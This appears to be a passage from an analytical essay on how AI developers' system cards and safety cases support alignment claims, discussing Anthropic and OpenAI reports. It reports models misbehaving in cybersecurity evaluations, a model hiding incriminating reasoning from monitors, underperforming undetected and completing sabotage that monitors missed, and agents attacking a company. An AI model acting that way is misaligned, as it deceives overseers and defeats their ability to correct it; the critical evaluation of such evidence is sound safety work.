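As with repeated searches, several pieces of evidence add much less if they could all be wrong for the same reason, and some overlap seems likely here. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models were well aligned, and Anthropic presumably judged that partly with the same sort of tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern that evaluators drawn largely from one family of models may agree because they share assumptions. It concludes that the card is thorough and honest about its limits, but that some of the card's verdicts are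 more confident than the methods warrant.

An argument that relies on comparison with an earlier model can also repeat a mistake made about that model. In the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that it had rated the risk from Fable 5 as very low and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. A month later it raised its rating to "low" because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The comparison between the two models may have been right, but the conclusion drawn from it could be no more reliable than the judgement about Fable 5.

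Anthropic deserves credit for the change to "low", which it made "even though we believed our arguments likely still supported a lower risk designation". The change allowed for the possibility that a written argument had missed something, which real incidents often reveal. But behaviour in actual systems led to the change, not anything researchers had found in activations.

The September 2026 documents for Claude Opus 5.5 follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) keeps the rating at "low" and refers readers to the August report for the reasons. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and adds that the company's alignment testing "still has limits". These scores support a prediction about the model's behaviour in similar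 scenarios, and the page doesn't claim that the model has no hidden aims.

A hurried reader of the page could still mistake work by METR, an organisation that assesses what AI systems can do, for independent support for the alignment claim. Just before the sentence about the audit, Anthropic mentions that METR was among the outside evaluators that had tested the model. But METR (2026) looked at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and writes that its summary doesn't attempt to assess whether the model has "particular alignment properties".

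### OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra claims that the model "is better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview cites behavioural evidence but none from Astra's activations. In a new set of evaluations, Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

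OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the company's monitors missed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

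Half as many flags for Astra as for Sol shows better behaviour only if the monitors aren't much worse at detecting Astra's misbehaviour. Suppose they flag 100 of Sol's 125 misaligned actions, or 80 per cent. They would raise about 50 flags for Astra if it took 63 such actions and they caught the same share. They would also raise 50 if Astra took 125 such actions and they caught only 40 per cent.

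There are reasons to think the monitors didn't get much worse in the simulation. As OpenAI points out, the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors. OpenAI's monitors also cover whole trajectories, not just the written reasoning, and a trajectory can reveal an unauthorised action even if the model never explains it. OpenAI could settle the matter by placing known violations in some of the transcripts, removing incriminating statements from the reasoning, and reporting how many violations the monitors catch for each model.

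OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers from this that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". The inference is fairly hedged but needs more support, because the overview does not give the search's detection rate on planted examples.

OpenAI concludes that its results show the importance of "alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought". This supports developing internal methods, among others, but OpenAI doesn't claim that its existing methods can replace what it has lost. It regards alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. In the overview, however, both protections depend heavily on Astra's writing and actions, so a model that could control its writing and actions well might defeat both protections at once.

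### How internal evidence enters a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers took an interest. A safety case sets out a main claim, the smaller claims that support it and the evidence for each, so a reader can see how the main claim would be affected if one piece of evidence were worthless.

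Suppose a developer wants to use a model to write code inside her company. She claims that the chance of successful sabotage within a year is below 1 per cent. From behavioural tests and experience with similar models, she estimates a 5 per cent chance that this one would attempt sabotage. A second model checks every change, and people review the important ones. In trials with planted sabotage, 10 per cent of saboteurs got past both checks at least once in a simulated year. The risk is then 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent.

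She also searches the model's activations for signs of hidden aims and finds none. Because her method found 40 per cent of planted aims, this result lowers the probability of attempted sabotage from 5 to about 3.1 per cent and the total risk from 0.5 to about 0.3 per cent. She could write, "We found no sign of hidden aims in the final model on 2,000 coding tasks, using a method that detected 40 per cent of planted aims." If a critic shows that the method doesn't work at all, the risk is still 0.5 per cent and her main claim still holds.

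Suppose she also wants the same model to maintain the monitoring system itself, with nobody reviewing its changes. Any attempt at sabotage would succeed, so the probability of an attempt has to be below 1 per cent. More behavioural tests won't help much if the model can recognise them, so the whole argument depends on the internal search. For a search that finds nothing to lower the probability from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the method must be able to detect about 81 per cent of hidden aims. A method that detects 40 per cent would leave the probability at 3.1 per cent, about three times her limit.

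She might find another method that detects 85 per cent of planted aims, which would be enough for her case as written. But the case would then depend on naturally arising aims being as easy to detect as planted ones, and nobody knows how to establish that. If the method detected only 40 per cent of natural aims, the document would look the same and its conclusion would be wrong. She would do better to change the plan, for example by having people approve any change to the monitoring system, so that the search is again only one of several supports for her conclusion.

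Anthropic's argument of August 2026 is closer to the first of these examples. The company argues that hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that, if it existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges in the limitations section that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An earlier document, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, presented the alignment assessment as one main claim and the model's inability to undermine that assessment as another, which helps readers see what the assessment depends on. If models become good enough to undermine it, the argument may have to rely more on internal evidence. Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many, and list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among its risks.

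A developer may also need a safety case before training a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training as part of development. At that stage, a developer can inspect only the model's predecessor or early snapshots, because the finished model doesn't exist yet.

Most of such a case therefore has to rest on containment. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that it paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. During the pause it worked on isolation and network controls, wider monitoring, and stronger alignment training and thresholds. It held back some larger runs for longer while it set higher safety and security standards for their training environment. Isolation limits what a model can do whether or not anyone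 has read its aims correctly. Internal evidence could still help, for instance if the developer ran probes on every snapshot and agreed in advance to pause when a probe raised an alarm. A clean reading on one snapshot would be a much weaker reason to relax the isolation, because the model would keep changing during training.
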